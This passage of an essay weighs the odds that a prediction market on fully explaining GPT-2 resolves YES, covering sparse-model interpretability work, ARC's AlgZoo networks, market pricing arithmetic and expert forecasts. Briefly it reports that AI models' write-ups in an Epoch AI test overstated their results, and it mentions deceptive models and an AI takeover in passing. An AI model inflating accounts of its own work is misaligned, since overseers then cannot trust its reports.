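The other limit is that the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and these models are as inefficient to run as they are to train. Gao proposes that researchers first design better measures of interpretability and use them to improve their models until they have an interpretable version of GPT-1, GPT-2's predecessor. They would then look for recurring patterns in it and use those to develop more efficient methods for GPT-2. GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters, nearly as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Making an interpretable version of it would also mean moving from Python to general English text.

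For existing models, the team proposed training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and connecting them with bridges. Each bridge is a pair of learned maps that translate activity between the two models, and there is one before every attention and MLP step. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the ordinary model's output when text passes through some layers of each model. If this works, a feature in the more readable sparse model should correspond to something in the ordinary one.

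Gao and colleagues tried it on an ordinary model with four layers. They prompted it with a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote classifier to its single-quote value, and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also tried to make it treat a "return" line as a "while" line, which had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. The results show that two features carry over at least partly, in a model a third as deep as GPT-2 small, but don't establish whether the two models compute those features in the same way.

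### A check from much smaller models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in January 2026. The networks do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC asks whether researchers can work out how accurate a network is by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. For a full understanding, the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained, counted in bits, must also not exceed the amount of selection that training applied.

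For a network with 10 parameters, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation used about 40 bits, which is plausibly how much information training put into the network. ARC calculated the rate by checking each region of possible inputs in turn, but the number of regions grows exponentially with network depth. For a network with 32 parameters, the team had to use approximate symmetries to shorten the work, and they believe they more or less understand the result.

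ARC tried and failed to fully explain a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons. Given ten numbers, the network picks the right position 95.3% of the time. ARC found that five of the neurons mostly track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent entry. Using this idea, the team built a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons had too many connections to untangle, and the small errors in the team's approximations added up.

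GPT-2 small has nearly 290,000 times as many parameters as the AlgZoo network that ARC could not fully explain. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ARC's standard is stricter than any Gao's team applied to its circuits, and nobody trained the AlgZoo networks to be readable. A judge could reasonably accept a looser explanation of GPT-2. ARC responds that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such models fully should be able to understand AlgZoo first.

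### What share of GPT-2 the results cover

Researchers using parameter decomposition try to explain the whole network by writing its weights as a sum of simple components, trained so that only a few matter on any given input. If the sum is exact, nothing is left over, whereas an autoencoder always leaves some error. Gao describes the approach as promising in his essay. The two 2025 papers that introduced its main versions tested it on toy networks, so their results do not add to the share of GPT-2 explained. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list incompleteness and scalability among its open problems.

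Parameter counts give an estimate of how much of GPT-2 small each of the main results involves. An attention head has about 197,000 parameters and an MLP about 4.7 million.

| Result | Parts involved | Share of all parameters | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit | 26 heads | about 4% | one type of sentence |
| Greater-than circuit | 7 heads, 4 MLPs | about 16% | year spans and some similar prompts |
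| Goodfire's transcoder | 12 MLPs | about 46% | any text, with 59% token accuracy |

These shares overstate what is understood, because they count a part as covered even if researchers know only what it does in one kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues give a stricter figure for their circuit, which uses 1.1% of the combinations of head and position in the sentence, because each head matters only at certain words. Goodfire's transcoder covers the most, but the team selected at most 160 of its features for closer study, fewer than 0.03% of the total. At least 111 of the model's 144 heads have no role in either circuit.

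## How likely a YES is before the deadline

The price, volume and number of traders on Gao's market are unverified. Prices on related questions are only a loose guide, and researchers' forecasts range from full success by 2028 to never. If the market resolves YES, it will probably be because AI systems did much of the research, which Gao would accept.

### How to read a long-dated price

If the true chance of YES is low, the market price is probably too high. Suppose a NO share costs 0.90 and a trader puts the chance of YES at 3%. The share is worth 0.97 to her, so she expects a gain of 0.07, or 7.8%. If the market has three years to run, that is about 2.5% a year. She can probably do better on questions that close next month, so she doesn't buy NO and push the price of YES down.

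More generally, let p be her estimate of YES, r the yearly return she could earn on other bets, and T the years left. She buys NO only if it costs less than (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T, and YES only if it costs less than p/(1 + r)^T. With p at 3%, r at 10% and three years left, those limits are 0.73 and 0.023, so she buys neither while the YES price is between 2.3% and 27%. That range extends much further above her estimate than below it, which is why prices of unlikely, distant events tend to get stuck too high.

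The effect shrinks as the deadline approaches. The top of her range is about 20% with twenty-five months left and about 12.5% with thirteen. So even now, the price could be 12% when every trader believes the chance of a YES is 3%.

Manifold's staff recognised this problem early and considered loans as a remedy. The site lends traders mana against their open bets, and they can stake that mana elsewhere. If it lent our trader half of her 0.90 without interest, she would have only 0.45 tied up, and the same expected gain would be a 15.6% return, or 4.9% a year over three years. How much this helps depends on the terms, and loans have not always been available. A trader commenting on Kendiukhov's market said that loans were back and thought they might make that market work a little.

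Because Gao decides the outcome, the price also reflects traders' guesses about how he would read his question. Suppose a trader gives a 1% chance that someone explains GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, and a 6% chance that someone explains either that model or a newly trained one of equal ability. If she gives a 60% chance that Gao would accept the new model, YES is worth 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 1%, or 4%, to her. Another trader could agree with her about the research but value YES at 6% because he is sure Gao would accept the new model.

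### Prices on related questions

Kendiukhov's market on GPT-2 is the most similar one with a known price. A much busier market, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, is about whether anyone will find a pattern inside a language model whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, is the judge. A third, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), was about a list of research questions that Neel Nanda proposed in December 2022.

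| Market | Price | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov, GPT-2 | 33% in April 2026 | 8 | 425 |
| Yudkowsky, unfamiliar patterns | 26% in May 2026 | 789 | about 400,000 |
| Nanda's 200 problems | resolved at 14% in January 2025 | 8 | 222 |

Kendiukhov's price reflects little more than the opinions of a few people. Manifold offers new users 1,000 mana, more than twice what everyone together had traded on his question. In September 2025 the price was 35% and the market had seven traders. Over about the next seven months, it gained one trader and 50 mana of volume. On Yudkowsky's market, by contrast, a purchase of 3,000 mana moved the price only from 32% to 35%.

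Kendiukhov's market can end only in YES and nominally stays open until 2055, so its 33% price would not be a forecast for 2028 even with more traders. If we take the 33% at face value and spread the chance evenly over those years, it comes to about 1.4% a year, which gives roughly 1.5% by the start of 2028 and 2.8% by the end of that year. An even spread is probably wrong, since AI could speed up the research a great deal, but the calculation shows that a 33% price implies little about a near deadline.

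Yudkowsky's question is harder to compare with Gao's. Finding a pattern behind something that only recent AI can do, such as talking like a person, would count. The question's description excludes a paper that found where GPT-J, an open language model, stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, because programmers in 2006 could already represent such a fact. Discovering a standard statistical method, such as nearest-neighbour matching, wouldn't count either.

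One such pattern in any language model would be enough for a YES in Yudkowsky's market, which is far less than an explanation of all of GPT-2. Anyone who explained GPT-2 would also have to explain how it writes fluent English, and would probably find an unfamiliar pattern along the way. If the two markets had the same deadline, Gao's should therefore have the lower price. But his deadline is at least a year later, and GPT-2 may contain only familiar methods in an enormous combination, which would mean a YES in Gao's market and a NO in Yudkowsky's.

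Someone had bought YES in Yudkowsky's Manifold market at 46% by January 2025, but the price had fallen to 26% by May 2026. Prices normally fall when a deadline approaches and nothing has happened that clearly qualifies. The price since May is unverified, and the deadline is the end of this month. Traders also had to guess at Yudkowsky's standards. One asked whether it would count if researchers extracted better causal models from a language model than anyone had built by older methods.

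The 14% for Nanda's list is a measured share, not a probability. The title of the market on that list uses the word "solved", but its rules counted every problem listed as having existing work. That count rose from 12 when the market opened in July 2023 to 29 at the end of 2024, or about one more each month. It probably misses some work, because it depended on somebody updating the list. A market's payout rule can differ widely from its title, so a YES on Gao's GPT-2 market could also mean less than its title suggests.

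### What researchers expect

In 2024, Gao gave a rough, low-confidence timetable for research on sparse autoencoders. He thought once researchers had a recipe they trusted, scaling it up might take another year. His main doubt was whether they could find the structures that matter in a huge sparse network where each node does something tiny and boring. By late 2025 his team was training weight-sparse models instead, so autoencoders had apparently not produced a recipe they trusted.

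In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao expected much more progress over the next few years but gave no date for GPT-2. He placed an interpretable GPT-1 before it, so meeting the earlier deadline would require both within thirteen months. One commenter proposed going even more gradually, starting with a full understanding of one-layer models, then two layers, four and so on. Reaching the twelve layers of GPT-2 small this way would take about five steps, and the earlier deadline would allow eleven weeks for each.

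Eric Ho, founder and chief executive of Goodfire, is far more optimistic. On *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he predicted that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028. His company sells interpretability, so he has a commercial reason to say this. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that nothing about a model is hidden, because researchers can see all of its weights and activity and need only learn how to look. But researchers have had GPT-2's weights since 2019 and still can't explain most of them. They lack a method, and we can't infer from full access how long it will take to find one.

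Nanda, by contrast, told Wiblin in July 2025 that he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of mattering enormously, but now saw a high chance that it would matter moderately. He was speaking mainly about the most advanced models, which are far larger than GPT-2, and about guarantees that a model isn't deceptive. But he also thinks models are too messy to understand fully, which makes a YES less likely. His forecast also supports a choice he has already made, since the team he leads has moved to pragmatic work.

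In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and was previously at OpenAI, made the most important new argument for optimism. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He went back to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. These looked like two unrelated concepts packed together, but he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later design improvements, with the same size and training data. He also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

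If Cammarata is right, researchers could study GPT-2's neurons directly, without using a second network to untangle them first. That would remove one of the main obstacles described earlier. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis and credits the improvement to changes in network design, so the 99% figure may not apply to a model from 2019. Researchers would also still have to explain the connections between neurons.

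Other researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. His figure isn't about GPT-2, and ARC's standard is strict, but even a hundred times that figure would be only 1%.

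Cammarata's work may also give Gao's employer, OpenAI, an interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire have discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. If they reach a deal, Gao could have to judge a claim from a company that OpenAI owns or works with.

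### How much of the research AI could do

The number of parts in GPT-2 is no longer much of an obstacle. If an AI agent spent an assumed $10 investigating each neuron and attention head in GPT-2 small, the total would be about $370,000. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) put the median OpenAI researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, so the survey would cost about as much as 154 days of that researcher's AI use. Automated systems already write explanations of single features and weights, and Cammarata recommends running experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations of neurons and circuits.

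Agents are also getting better at routine research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed on their own 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Agents this capable could run most of an interpretability team's experiments, though someone would have to catch the failures.

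AI models have done much worse at inventing methods, which understanding GPT-2 seems to require. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

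The write-ups from Epoch AI's test also overstated the results. This would be a particular problem for Gao, because an AI's long account of GPT-2 could sound complete and still be wrong in ways that only a strict test would reveal. But strict tests currently give agents little guidance. An agent can improve a method quickly if each attempt scores slightly better, but not while every attempt scores zero, as on Gao's strongest metrics. Researchers would first have to find a test that is strict enough to convince him and still rewards partial progress.

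All this could change if AI overtakes human researchers. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%.

Their figures allow a rough estimate for the later deadline, the end of 2028. Let c be the chance that such AI arrives in time, a the chance of a YES if it does, and b the chance of a YES if it doesn't. The overall chance of a YES is then ca + (1 − c)b. Guesses of 25% for a and 2% for b give 6.6% with Erdil's figure for c and 13.5% with 50% for Kokotajlo. The guess for a is well below 100% because the AI might arrive only a few months before the deadline, Gao might reject an explanation that no person can follow, or an AI takeover might lead him to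 cancel the market.

For the start of 2028, all three numbers should be lower. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so c might be anywhere from 7% to 50%. If a is 10% and b is 1%, the chance of a YES is between 1.6% and 5.5%.

For the later deadline, the term ca makes up about three-quarters of the total with Erdil's figure and more than nine-tenths with Kokotajlo's. A trader who wants to improve these estimates would therefore learn more from the next measurements of AI's ability to invent research methods than from the discovery of another circuit in GPT-2 small.
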